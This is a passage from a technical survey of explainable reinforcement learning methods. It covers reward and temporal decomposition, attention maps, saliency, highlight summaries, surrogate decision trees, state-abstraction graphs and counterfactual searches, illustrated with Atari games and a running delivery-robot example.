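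Juozapaitis and colleagues show the consequence in a small grid world with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. An agent trained by the earlier method stood directly below a treasure and pushed against the wall until the game ended. The cause was visible in its separate Q-values. Taking the treasure would end the game, while the gold forecast for every other move included gold that the agent was expected to fetch later but never did.

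Another existing method had a less obvious flaw. Its forecasts described the agent as it behaved during training, when it sometimes made random moves to explore. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that their rule leads to the correct value for every type of reward when the values are stored in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but the network version came very close to the true values in the grid world, where they could be calculated.

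They also decomposed the reward in lunar lander into eight types. Four were shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, for instance by rewarding the craft for nearing the pad. The explanations showed that near the landing site, the shaping rewards for speed and distance influenced the agent's decisions more than the danger of crashing, which one would expect to dominate. The agent landed well, but its designers learned that the shaping rewards had largely replaced the real objective. In the agent trained by the earlier method, the researchers also found large positive forecasts for a reward type that could only be a penalty. They traced this error, which a single total would probably have hidden, to the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights.

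*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the technique to many actor-critic algorithms and uses it to diagnose agents during development. In these agents, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates their value to train the actor. The decomposed values show what shaped the policy, but unlike in the robot, they do not directly determine the action.

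The robot's chart shows the dispatcher that damage decided the matter, but not the barrier or anything else that made damage likely on the short route. Bekkemoen describes several attempts to fill this gap by combining reward decomposition with other methods, including one that links each reward type to the input features behind it. The chart also omits the behaviour that earns the reward. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) makes this criticism of existing methods for agents with several objectives. Its example is a simulated running robot that must balance speed against energy. Long leaps make the robot faster and short strides save energy, but the value of each objective doesn't show that the robot is leaping.

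### When each reward should arrive

A Q-value also combines rewards from different times into one number. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down along a row of four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. These values are close, even though one path leads to a single large reward and the other to four small ones.

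Their method, temporal reward decomposition, replaces the single Q-value with a list of the rewards expected at each of the next $N$ steps, followed by one entry for everything later:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}[R_t],\ \mathbb{E}[\gamma R_{t+1}],\ \ldots,\ \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N-1}R_{t+N-1}],\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^iR_{t+i}\Big]\Big).$$

For the drone, the list for down is (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) and the list for up is (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26). Both routes lead to 4 points, and the drone chooses down because the points come sooner. Since the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, each list adds up to the ordinary Q-value, and the agent can choose actions as before.

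To train the list, Towers and colleagues use the fact that a reward two steps away will be one step away after the next move. They train the first entry to match the reward the agent actually receives, and each later entry to match the discounted entry one place earlier in the next state's list. Training only the list's total did not work, because many different lists have the same total. For long tasks, one entry can cover several steps, so six entries of five steps each reach as far ahead as thirty single-step entries.

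Towers and colleagues used published agents for three Atari video games as teachers for new agents that produce the list. The new agents scored almost as well as their teachers, and training ran about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274. Using an existing agent as a teacher makes the method more attractive to someone who already has one, although the lists describe the new agent and not its teacher.

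The reader sees a graph of expected reward over, say, the next 40 steps. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at descending aliens, the graph has a peak every eight or nine steps. The nearest peaks are sharp, while the third and fourth spread over several steps because the agent cannot predict exactly when those shots will land. A second graph can compare two actions. In the submarine game Seaquest, firing now brings a reward slightly earlier than waiting, and then the two forecasts converge. Firing now therefore makes little difference in the long run, which the Q-values alone could not show.

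The graph does not show what a reward is for, so a dip 20 steps ahead could mean damage or delay. Towers and colleagues suggest combining their method with reward types to tell these apart. The graph also does not always show how confident the agent is. A forecast of 0.5 (before discounting) means an even chance of getting 1 if the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, but it might mean a one-in-four chance of getting 2 if that reward is also possible. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, similarly argue that value functions hide the timing of events. They explain an action by the sequence of outcomes expected to follow it.

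### Forecasts of things other than reward

Many people would rather hear about collisions or minutes than about units of reward. Saulières finds that among works that explain an action by its expected outcome, 16 describe future states and 10 describe future rewards. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, make such forecasts part of the decision itself. The designer supplies a list of meaningful features $F$, such as energy used or time spent in some area. One network predicts how much of each feature the agent will accumulate after an action, and a second network $\hat C$ turns those predictions into a Q-value:

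$$\hat Q(s,a)=\hat C\big(\hat Q_F(s,a)\big).$$

The second network receives only the predictions, so they must contain all the information that matters to the choice. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the reward types and $\hat C$ adds them up.

When $\hat C$ is a neural network, a difference in a prediction no longer translates directly into a difference in value. Lin and colleagues solve this with integrated gradients, a technique from work on explaining image classifiers. They start with the predictions for the rejected action, $x_b$, change them gradually into those for the chosen action, $x_a$, and average the sensitivity of $\hat C$ to each feature along the way:

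$$\theta_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial\hat C}{\partial x_i}\big(x_b+\alpha(x_a-x_b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Multiplying each $\theta_i$ by the difference in feature $i$ gives contributions that add up exactly to the difference in Q-values. Suppose the robot predicts minutes of travel $m$ and number of collisions $k$, and values them by the formula $10-0.5m-5k^2$. The long route, with 9 minutes and 0.2 expected collisions, has a Q-value of 5.3. The short route, with 2 minutes and 1 collision, has a Q-value of 4.0. The average sensitivity to collisions between the two routes is −6, so the long route's 0.8 fewer collisions contribute +4.8. Its seven extra minutes contribute −3.5. The contributions sum to 1.3, the difference in Q-values, and collisions alone are the minimal sufficient explanation.

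The most informative cases from Lin and colleagues are those in which the agent was wrong. In cart pole, the cart was near the right edge of its track, and the agent sensibly pushed left because of the cart's position. The researchers then mirrored the situation, with the cart near the left edge. The agent still pushed left, towards failure, and the explanation cited only the pole's angle. The agent had not learned that the left edge was dangerous. In a strategy game the researchers built in StarCraft II, the agent ignored an attack in the bottom lane and lost. Its predictions showed that it was saving money for an assault in the top lane. The researchers found that it had probably never lost to such an attack in training, and suggested training it against more varied opponents.

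These examples also show that such an explanation describes what the agent expects, which may be wrong. Lin and colleagues compared the predictions with simulations of what the agent did next, and the errors were small by the end of training. They used states the agent reaches in normal play, so the comparison is weaker evidence of accuracy in unusual ones.

The main drawback is that people must choose the list of features. Lin and colleagues argue that many applications already have meaningful variables, and that without them people have to interpret highlighted pixels. In their tests, agents with embedded predictions did as well as standard ones. But the list limits what an explanation can contain. If nobody thought to include noise, the robot can only explain choices involving noise in other terms, and if noise matters a great deal, it may fail to learn a good policy at all.

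### Attention as a bottleneck

For agents that work from images, a developer can restrict what reaches the part that decides. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built such an agent for Atari games. A vision network divides the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 cells and computes a key $k_{ij}$ and a value $v_{ij}$ for each. A second network, which has a memory, sends out four queries at every step. The better a cell's key matches a query $q$, the more weight the cell gets:

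$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'}\exp(q\cdot k_{i'j'})}, \qquad \text{answer}=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,v_{ij}.$$

The weights for each query sum to 1. The deciding network receives information about the screen only through the four answers, so a cell with almost no weight contributes almost nothing.

The reader sees the game with bright patches over the cells that receive attention weight. In Ms. Pac-Man, the patches extend ahead along the corridors the agent might take, including empty ones, which suggests that it is checking for ghosts. In Space Invaders, they stay on either side of the player's ship, and the agent dodges when a bullet crosses one. Part of each query refers to content and part to position, so the reader can also tell whether the agent was looking for a kind of object or watching a particular place.

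They tested whether the patches matter to the agent's actions. In Seaquest, they pasted a fish into the image at a time and place where none had ever appeared. The agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired. The fish was only pixels and could not die, so the agent turned back and fired again. In four games, they also removed all weights below a tenth of the highest one, and performance did not suffer.

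With the bottleneck, the agent's median score over 57 games was 407%, against 285% for a standard network, on a scale where a human player scores 100%. However, it did far worse than the standard network in some games. In Chopper Command it scored 12% and the standard network scored 5,885%, so a developer cannot assume that adding attention will be harmless on a new task.

A bright patch shows where the agent looks but not what it responds to there. Bekkemoen asks whether a patch over a car means that the agent responds to the car, its colour or its edges. The patch may not mark exactly where the information came from, because the vision network mixes neighbouring cells and retains information from earlier frames. Mott and colleagues say that their maps may not explain everything, and researchers dispute whether attention counts as an explanation. The maps also leave out rewards and alternatives,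 so a dispatcher who saw a patch over the barrier would not know what the robot would have done if the barrier had not been there.

### Announced intentions and named subtasks

Someone working beside a robot may care more about its next move than about its reasons. Bekkemoen describes a method by Fukuchi and colleagues (2017) in which a human expert gives an agent instructions while it learns. If an episode brings a high reward, the method assumes that the agent followed the instructions and stores them with the situations where they applied. In similar situations later, the agent reuses the expert's words to announce its plan, for example "I will go left". Other researchers have built driving agents that draw an overhead map of the road with nearby objects and the planned route.

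These announcements are quick to understand and cover several steps, but they don't give reasons. A colleague who hears "I will take the long route" knows to step aside, but a dispatcher can't learn anything about damage from it. The spoken version is also less closely connected to the decision than a decomposed Q-value is, because the agent doesn't use the stored phrase to choose its route. The phrase will mislead if the assumption about high rewards was wrong. The driving map shows what the agent has perceived as well as where it intends to go, so a passenger could notice that a pedestrian is missing from the map.

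Developers can make longer plans visible by dividing a task into subtasks. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy chooses a subtask and a lower-level policy carries it out. A delivery robot built this way might display the subtasks "go to the junction", "take the long route" and "hand over the parcel". Bekkemoen describes several ways to make the high-level policy readable. Shu and colleagues (2018) label each subtask in human language, and Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2022) write the high-level policy of a driving agent as a program that can overrule the lower levels for safety.

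A reader can follow such a plan without thinking about every turn of a wheel, but those details may matter. If the robot hits a wall while taking the long route, the display will correctly name the subtask but show nothing about the steering. Bekkemoen notes that these methods can explain only why the agent chose its high-level actions, and that nobody has a general way to divide a task into subtasks. People can interpret the top of the hierarchy only when its subtasks match units they recognise.

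### Generating altered situations

Generative models, which learn to produce new images similar to their training images, let people explore what an agent would do in other situations. Yang and colleagues (2019), whose method is included in Bekkemoen's review, build such a model into the agent. The agent compresses each image into a few separate dimensions that people can interpret, and its policy uses those dimensions to choose an action. An analyst can then change one dimension, redraw the image and see whether the action changes.

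Two better-known methods are post hoc by the definitions used here, because they leave the trained agent unchanged. They appear in the same category because they train a large model of their own and produce the same kind of explanation. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) starts with a game image and an action the agent did not take, and looks for a small change to the image that would make the agent take that action. In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots, but moves right when a particular enemy is removed from the image. The reader compares the two images, with the differences highlighted, and infers that the enemy was the reason.

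Their search takes place in a compressed version of the agent's internal representation. If $z_0$ is the point for the current image and $a'$ the wanted action, the program minimises

$$\lVert z-z_0\rVert^2+\log\big(1-\pi(z,a')\big).$$

The first term keeps the new point close to the old one, and the second falls as the agent becomes more likely to take $a'$. A generator then produces an image to match the new action probabilities. The generator also receives a summary of the original image, which Olson and colleagues train to contain as little information as possible about the agent's action, so that the generator uses the probabilities. The search changes the agent's internal representation, and the image is generated afterwards, so an analyst should still show the image to the agent and check that its action changes.

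In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) use a program that doesn't need a particular image to start from. It generates situations with a property the user specifies, such as a high Q-value for braking or low Q-values for every action. When they asked for Seaquest images in which the agent valued a given action highly, many showed the submarine almost out of oxygen. Such images appeared for every action, although surfacing is the only sensible one when oxygen is that low. The agent had evidently not learned to surface for air, and when they watched it play, suffocation was its main cause of death. Looking through a handful of generated images was much easier than searching the 10,000 recorded frames.

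Both methods can produce images that the game never could. An agent's response to an impossible scene may have no bearing on how the agent behaves in use, and people who notice that the scene is impossible may stop trusting the explanation. Olson and colleagues compared their method, which generates images that stay close to the original, with one that retrieves real frames. Real frames are always possible, but even with 25 million to choose from, the nearest one was sometimes quite different from the original.

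The defect may also be too small to notice. A ball in an Atari game occupies a few pixels, so a generator can leave it out and still reproduce the image almost perfectly. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore train theirs to be especially accurate in the regions that influence the agent, and to produce images that the agent responds to as it does to the originals. They tested this by having agents play from reconstructed images. In Pong, the agent scored 14 points, the same as with the real images, but −8 with images from a standard generator. In Qbert, the score fell from 64 to 31 even with the improved generator, so its images must have lost or distorted something the agent relied on.

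## The case for explaining an agent after it is trained

An owner whose agent already performs well has little reason to retrain it just to get explanations. Post hoc methods do not change the agent, so they cannot make it perform worse. An analyst who finds one explanation unhelpful can also try another on the same agent.

Bekkemoen points out that some tasks may also need a model that nobody can read. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) copied the network that controls a simulated running robot into a decision tree. The tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. A smaller policy in some other form might exist, but an owner cannot count on finding one. Post hoc methods also work on programs that were never trained. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) applies its method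 to a version of the chess program Stockfish that searches ahead and scores positions with a heuristic.

Which methods an analyst can use depends on what the owner hands over.

| Method | What it produces | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | A picture with the influential parts highlighted | The inside of the network |
| Perturbation saliency | The same kind of picture | Q-values or action scores for altered inputs |
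| Highlight clips | Short videos of important moments | Q-values, and a simulator or recordings |
| Surrogate tree | A decision tree that imitates the agent | Actions, Q-values or action probabilities, and a simulator |
| State abstraction graph | A diagram of grouped states and the moves between them | A log of states and actions |
| Query templates | Sentences that answer set questions | A log, and a list of named conditions |
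| Foil policy | A comparison of the agent's plan with the user's | The policy and a model of the environment |
| Temporal policy decomposition | The chance of each event at each future step | The agent's actions, and experience that includes other actions |
| Robustness region | The nearby states in which the action stays the same | The agent's action in any state the analyst makes up |

To let someone compute a robustness region, an agent's owner only needs to provide a remote service that accepts a state and returns an action. A log may be even easier to obtain, but it contains no evidence about situations the agent never encountered.

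### Altering the input and measuring the change

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, find the influential parts of a game screen by blurring one small spot at a time. Let $I$ be the current frame, $A$ a blurred copy of it, and $M$ a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen pixel and fades to 0 around it. The altered frame is

$$I' = I\odot(1-M) + A\odot M,$$

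where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. If the spot contains a ball, the ball is still there, but its position is less certain. Covering it with a grey square would also hide the ball, but would add edges that the network might react to.

The program then gives the network both frames and measures how far its output moves:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I) - u(I')\rVert^2.$$

Here $u$ is the list of scores that the network converts into action probabilities. Repeating this at every fifth pixel produces a map of the screen. These agents also estimate the value of their situation, so a second map can show what influences that estimate. The older gradient method finds the tiny change in the pixels that would alter the output most. That change often has no physical meaning, which makes its maps hard to read.

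The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. Greydanus and colleagues thought from the videos that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The maps showed that while lining up the shot, the agent responded to its own paddle and hardly at all to the ball. The researchers concluded that it had learned a precise routine that works only because this opponent is predictable. But the agent has a memory and the method blurs only the latest frame, so the agent may still have been using the ball's earlier positions.

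In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps helped to explain why several partly trained agents kept running into ghosts. The agents were not tracking the ghosts, which led the researchers to check the reward. They found that being caught by a ghost brought a reward of zero instead of a penalty.

The researchers also tested the method on agents they had trained to rely on a known cue. They added a row of pixels to each frame that encoded an expert's next move, and trained the agents to predict that move. Control agents got random pixels instead. Both kinds played well and looked alike, but the maps showed that only the first kind relied on the extra pixels. The researchers then asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. After watching plain videos, 35.5% correctly chose the control agent, and 58.1% did after watching videos with the maps added. Everyone saw the plain videos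 first, so some of the improvement may have come from watching twice.

When the question is about one particular action, blurring can highlight features that are irrelevant to that action. Puri and colleagues discuss a chess position in which Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but earlier methods highlight it because removing it makes every white move worse. A method that measures changes across all actions also highlights a certain black pawn, because removing it makes a different bishop move attractive, even though the value of the chosen move stays the same.

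Their refinement turns the Q-values into shares that sum to 1 and measures how much the share of the chosen action $\hat a$ falls when the state changes from $s$ to $s'$:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a).$$

If every action loses about the same value, as when White loses its queen, the shares stay the same and $\Delta p$ is close to zero. To deal with the pawn, they compare the shares of the other actions before and after the change. The difference $D$ (a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match) gives $K=1/(1+D)$. The final score is

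$$S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p},$$

which is low whenever either part is low.

At the delivery robot's junction, Q-values of 5.3 and 4.0 give the long route a share of 0.79. If lifting the barrier raises the short route's Q-value to 7.0, the long route's share drops to 0.15, so $\Delta p$ is 0.63. There is only one other action, so $K$ is 1 and the barrier scores 0.77. A heavier parcel that lowered both Q-values by 2 would score zero. The scores depend on the units of reward. If the designers multiplied every reward by ten, the robot would behave exactly as before, but the barrier's score would rise to almost 1.

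Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players. Players solved 57% of them without a map, 72% with the refined maps and 41% with maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues, which often highlighted irrelevant pieces. The paper describes a third type of map as slightly better than none in its text but lists it at 25% in its table, so the exact figures deserve some caution. In a separate test, the refined maps closely matched three strong players' judgments of which pieces mattered. This makes the maps useful for teaching chess, but Stockfish may not weigh the pieces as those players do. The method also removes only one piece at a time, so it misses the effects of combinations of pieces and cannot show that an empty square was important.

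### Choosing which moments to show

A saliency map covers one moment, and an agent may act for hours. Most of that time is uninformative, like a self-driving car waiting in traffic. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, therefore pick out the moments in which the choice of action matters most. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

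At the robot's junction, the importance is 5.3 − 4.0 = 1.3. In a wide corridor where keeping left is worth 5.0 and keeping right is worth 4.9, the importance is only 0.1, so the summary would include the junction before the corridor.

The program runs the agent in a simulator and keeps a fixed number of clips as a summary. When the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one in the summary, the program replaces that state's clip with one of the new state. Each clip includes the moments before and after the important state, since a single frame would mean little. In their tests, Amir and Amir used 50 simulated games and kept five clips of 40 steps each, with a minimum interval between clips to prevent overlap.

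They tested the clips with three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and earned a bonus for choosing the better player. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with the highlights as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In the opening clips, the best agent took more risks, which some viewers mistook for poor play. People's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy, perhaps because they could not know what a summary had left out.

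Important moments can resemble one another, so a summary may contain five versions of the same escape. A variant of the method compares each new state only with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. In a second study, with 48 people, this variant made the two weakest agents easier to tell apart, partly because its summary showed the weaker one being caught.

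The gap is a crude measure of importance. Suppose the robot could also drive into a wall, with a Q-value of −20. The gap at the junction would rise to 25.3, although the choice between the two routes would be no more important. The Q-values are also the agent's own estimates, so a poor agent's values may miss a danger, and the summary will then omit that moment. Amir and Amir suggest averaging importance over several agents or, to compare two agents, showing the states where they act differently.

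### Copying the agent into a tree

Bastani and colleagues use essentially the same gap in VIPER, their method for training a surrogate decision tree to imitate a trained network. If a tree is fitted only to a record of the network's choices, a small mistake can take it into a state that the network never visited, for which the tree has no training examples.

VIPER therefore lets the latest tree control the environment and records what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches. It adds these cases to the earlier ones, trains a new tree and repeats the process, and finally keeps the tree that performs best. This much comes from an existing method called DAGGER. What VIPER adds is to draw each case for training with a probability proportional to

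$$\tilde\ell(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of following the network's policy from that state. For an agent that always takes its best action, this equals the gap in HIGHLIGHTS. The junction again gets 1.3, and a state with a gap of 13 would turn up ten times as often. A tree of limited size then spends its branches on decisions where errors are expensive. If the network supplies only action probabilities, their logarithms can stand in for Q-values.

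In Pong, with positions and velocities as input instead of pixels, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAGGER needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459. A version of cart pole needed only three nodes.

Their main aim was to prove how the tree would behave. In a simplified Pong with a single paddle, they used a program that checks logical formulas to search for any starting position from which a 31-node tree would lose. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. They added one rule to the tree, ran the check again and proved that the tree never loses. Checking took under five seconds. The original network did not fail from that starting position, but they could not tell whether it would fail from another. Because the proof covers only the tree, it helps an owner only if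 the tree plays in place of the network.

If the owner keeps the network, the explanation only approximates it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also argues that VIPER grows trees too deep for people to work through.

### Drawing behaviour as a graph

State abstraction gives an overview of the agent's behaviour by merging similar states into the nodes of a graph. For the robot, one node might be "barrier down, battery above 20%". An arrow labelled "long route, 95%" could lead from that node to "at the depot", and another labelled "5%" could lead to "battery low".

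*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method of this kind called CAPS. The user first supplies conditions in plain English. CAPS then collects up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour and groups the states into clusters at several levels of detail. It picks the level that best balances accurate transitions against readability, and labels each cluster with the user's conditions.

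The graph shows what the agent does but not the risk of future safety violations. Shefin and colleagues therefore train two more Q-functions for the finished policy, one to predict future task reward and one to predict future safety violations, and label each node with their averages. The safety Q-function can also control a safety shield. If the predicted risk of an action exceeds a threshold, a separate safety policy chooses a different action, so the owner can change what the system does without retraining the agent.

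They tested the graphs on an agent that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. For the ordinary agent, the graph predicted 63% of actions correctly. When an adversary replaced some of the agent's actions, this fell to 43%, and for three agents with safety measures it was between 32% and 34%. Such a graph may describe the overall route fairly well, but it predicts the next action poorly.

They also asked 270 people what an agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would succeed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

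| Explanation | Agents without a safety measure | Agents with one |
|---|---|---|
| Task and risk values only | 48% | 69% |
| Graph only | 60% | 74% |
| Graph with both values | 60% | 77% |

The values added little to the graph, and nothing for the agents most in need of explanation.

### Answering a question the user asks

So far the analyst or the program has decided what to explain. Hayes and Shah (2017) instead let people question a robot through fixed templates, such as "when will you do this?" Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe and test their method in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*.

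The program needs a log of past behaviour and a set of predicates, which are named yes-or-no conditions. Suppose the robot's predicates are "barrier down", "battery above 20%" and "carrying a parcel". To answer "when will you take the long route?", the program finds every logged state in which the robot did so and writes each as three digits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If it finds 111 and 110, the third digit makes no difference, and a standard algorithm for simplifying logical formulas removes it. The program then fills in a sentence: "I take the long route when the barrier is down and the battery is above 20%."

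This works well if the predicates separate the actions. In cart pole and mountain car, Terra and colleagues gave each feature two levels, low and high, and every combination of levels appeared among the cases for an action, so the formula simplified to "always" and the method produced no explanation. The computation needed to simplify the formula also grows exponentially with the number of predicates.

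Their replacement groups similar logged states and reports the most frequent conditions in each group, so it can always produce an answer. A large language model translates the user's question into a database query, but a template writes the reply, because the language models they tried left out some of the data. With two levels per feature, the replacement predicted the agent's actions about as well as the original method in the two tasks where both worked. With six levels, it averaged 80% over four tasks. However, its explanations can be long. The one for an agent that tilts phone antennas had about 21 conditions, some of which combined five measurements.

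Terra and colleagues also turned the explanatory sentences into rules and used those rules to choose actions in place of the agent. In an early cart-pole test, the rules matched 73% of the agent's actions but earned only 17% of the maximum reward. A person who relied on the sentences would predict most individual actions correctly but still misjudge how an episode ends.

A dispatcher who expected the short route may want to know what would have happened on it. Van der Waa and colleagues (2018) simulate that alternative, called the foil. As Ruggeri and colleagues describe the method, it sets up a second policy that acts as the person expected and compares the most likely course of events under each policy. The explanation lists states, actions and rewards in simplified terms. For the robot, it might compare a nine-minute trip without damage to a two-minute trip with a collision at the barrier.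 A foil can cover a whole plan, which suits someone who objects to the agent's strategy rather than to a single step.

Ruggeri and colleagues object that the method requires a full model of the environment, which many owners lack, and that it considers only the most likely course of events. Suppose the short route ends in a collision 40% of the time. The most likely outcome is then a safe trip, so the comparison would make the robot's detour look pointless, even though the robot took it because of the collision risk.

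### Forecasting events step by step

Temporal policy decomposition, the method of Ruggeri and colleagues, keeps the less likely outcomes in view. The user chooses an outcome $o$, such as a reward or an event. For an event, $o$ is 1 when it happens and 0 when it does not. The explanation gives the expected outcome $h$ steps after the action, for each step up to a chosen limit:

$$O_h(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1})\mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right].$$

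For an event, this number is the probability that it occurs at that step. Towers and colleagues break up rewards over time in a similar way, but they train a new agent to do it. Here a separate program makes the forecasts, and the agent is not changed.

The program first learns running totals, where $Q_h$ is the discounted sum of outcomes up to step $h$, and then recovers each step by subtraction:

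$$Q_h(s,a)\ \text{moves towards}\ o+\gamma\,Q_{h-1}(s',a'), \qquad O_h=\frac{Q_h-Q_{h-1}}{\gamma^h}.$$

With $\gamma=1$, if the robot has a 0.2 chance of arriving by step 5 and a 0.9 chance of arriving by step 6, its chance of arriving exactly at step 6 is 0.7. The next action $a'$ always comes from the agent's policy, even when something else chose the first action. The program can therefore learn from exploratory data and forecast what would follow an action the agent would never take.

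The test used a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger and can run out of fuel. Each attempted move uses one unit of fuel, and one in ten moves fails because of traffic. With ten units, the forecast showed a pickup at step 4 or 5 and a drop-off around step 10. With nine units, it showed refuelling first and a pickup from about step 18. The two forecasts reveal a threshold between nine and ten units that nobody had written down. They also show that a taxi starting with ten units may still refuel, because an early delay makes it head for the gas station.

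Another comparison looked at a taxi that went south instead of east. Going south led to an early pickup but carried about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. The choice makes more sense given the forecast for east, which carried a comparable risk and added a long detour for fuel. A developer who dislikes both results would learn that the penalty for running out of fuel may be too small.

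This world was small enough for Ruggeri and colleagues to calculate the true probabilities. The forecasts' mean squared errors were below 0.001, or a typical error of at most about three percentage points. The worst errors were much larger, reaching 0.28 for actions the agent chose and 0.78 for actions it rejected. The method is meant to answer "why not" questions, which depend on the rejected actions, so a user could occasionally get a badly wrong answer to one. Ruggeri and colleagues propose adding uncertainty estimates to the forecasts.

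### Searching for the change that flips an action

Every method so far that approximates the agent can get its behaviour wrong. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) cites the errors of surrogates and evidence that saliency maps can be unreliable, and avoids approximation by querying the agent directly. The queries are used to find how far the situation can change before the agent's action does, and the smallest change that would alter the action.

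The analyst describes each state by a few variables. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical variables, plus 1 for each categorical variable that differs. The program starts from the state in question and queries the agent in every state one unit away. If the agent chooses the same action as in the starting state, the program goes on to that state's neighbours; otherwise it records the state and does not search past it. The connected set of states with the same action is the robustness region, and the recorded states closest to the start are the minimal counterfactuals.

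If the robot's battery level changes in steps of 10%, a search from "barrier down, battery at 60%" finds that the robot takes the long route at every level from 30% to 100%, a region of eight states. Raising the barrier changes the robot's action in one step, while draining the battery to 20% takes four, so the raised barrier is the minimal counterfactual. This ranking depends on how the analyst describes the state. If the battery were only "low" or "high", draining it would also count as one step.

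Elashkin and Grumberg tried the search on a simpler taxi task, including on agents at different stages of training. When the fully trained agent was beside its passenger and chose "pick up", the region contained only three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi by one square changed the action. When the same agent was driving south towards a passenger, the region contained 125 of the task's 500 states. A small region is not necessarily a fault, because some actions are correct in only one place.

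A small region was a warning sign in another task, where an agent crosses an empty room to a goal. The agent moved forward from two positions, but the region contained 16 states for the first and only two for the second, where placing the agent one square higher made it turn. The researchers considered the second decision brittle because an empty room doesn't require such precision, and the agent's score would not have revealed the problem.

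Because the answers come from the agent, they are exactly true of its policy at the time of the search. The method assumes that the agent always takes the same action in the same state and that the variables have discrete values. Large regions take many queries, so a faster version stops once it has found all the nearest changes and leaves the rest of the region unmapped. The search can also pass through states that could never occur, which make up 96 of the taxi task's 500 states. If the variables are raw pixels, the smallest change might be a few altered pixels that mean nothing to a person.

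## Which questions each kind of agent can answer

Many explanation methods answer only one or two of the six questions. Bekkemoen's three tables, one for each kind of agent, show which questions each group of methods answers, and the table below combines them. A tick means that a group offers that type of answer. The last two columns, also from Bekkemoen, mark explanations that refer to later consequences and explanations that use the model of the environment. An asterisk marks a broad group that he credits with more than his text describes, so a blank in those rows is inconclusive.

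| Group of methods | Studies | How | What | Why | Why not | What if | How to | Consequences | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable agents | 18 | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Surrogates | 34 | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Feature importance, such as saliency maps | 41 | some | | ✓ | | | | | |
| Written justifications, built in | 4 | | | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| Expected outcomes | 17 | | | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
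| Announced intentions | 5 | | ✓ | | | | | ✓ | |
| Generative models | 4 | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Important moments* | 21 | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | | |
| State abstraction, post hoc* | 8 | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | ✓ | |
| Query templates and similar* | 5 | | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | |
| Subtasks* | 8 | | | partly | | | | | |
| Readable reward functions* | 5 | | | | | | | | ✓ |
| Visual analytics* | 7 | ✓ | | | | | | | |

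"Some" refers to methods such as SHAP, which can also describe an agent's behaviour as a whole. "Partly" means that subtasks explain only high-level choices. Visual analytics systems are interactive dashboards that experts use to explore an agent's behaviour and training. A few studies belong to more than one group.

More studies use feature importance methods than any other kind, although together these methods answer only one question. Their maps are easy to show to people. Generative models answer three questions that the maps do not, but only four studies use them.

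### Two kinds of answer to "why"

The question "Why did the delivery robot take the long route?" can be answered with "because the barrier is down" or "because the short route would probably end in a collision". Readable policies and surrogates give the conditions that led to the action, while outcome methods give the results the agent predicts from it. Both groups have a tick under "why", and they differ only in the column for consequences.

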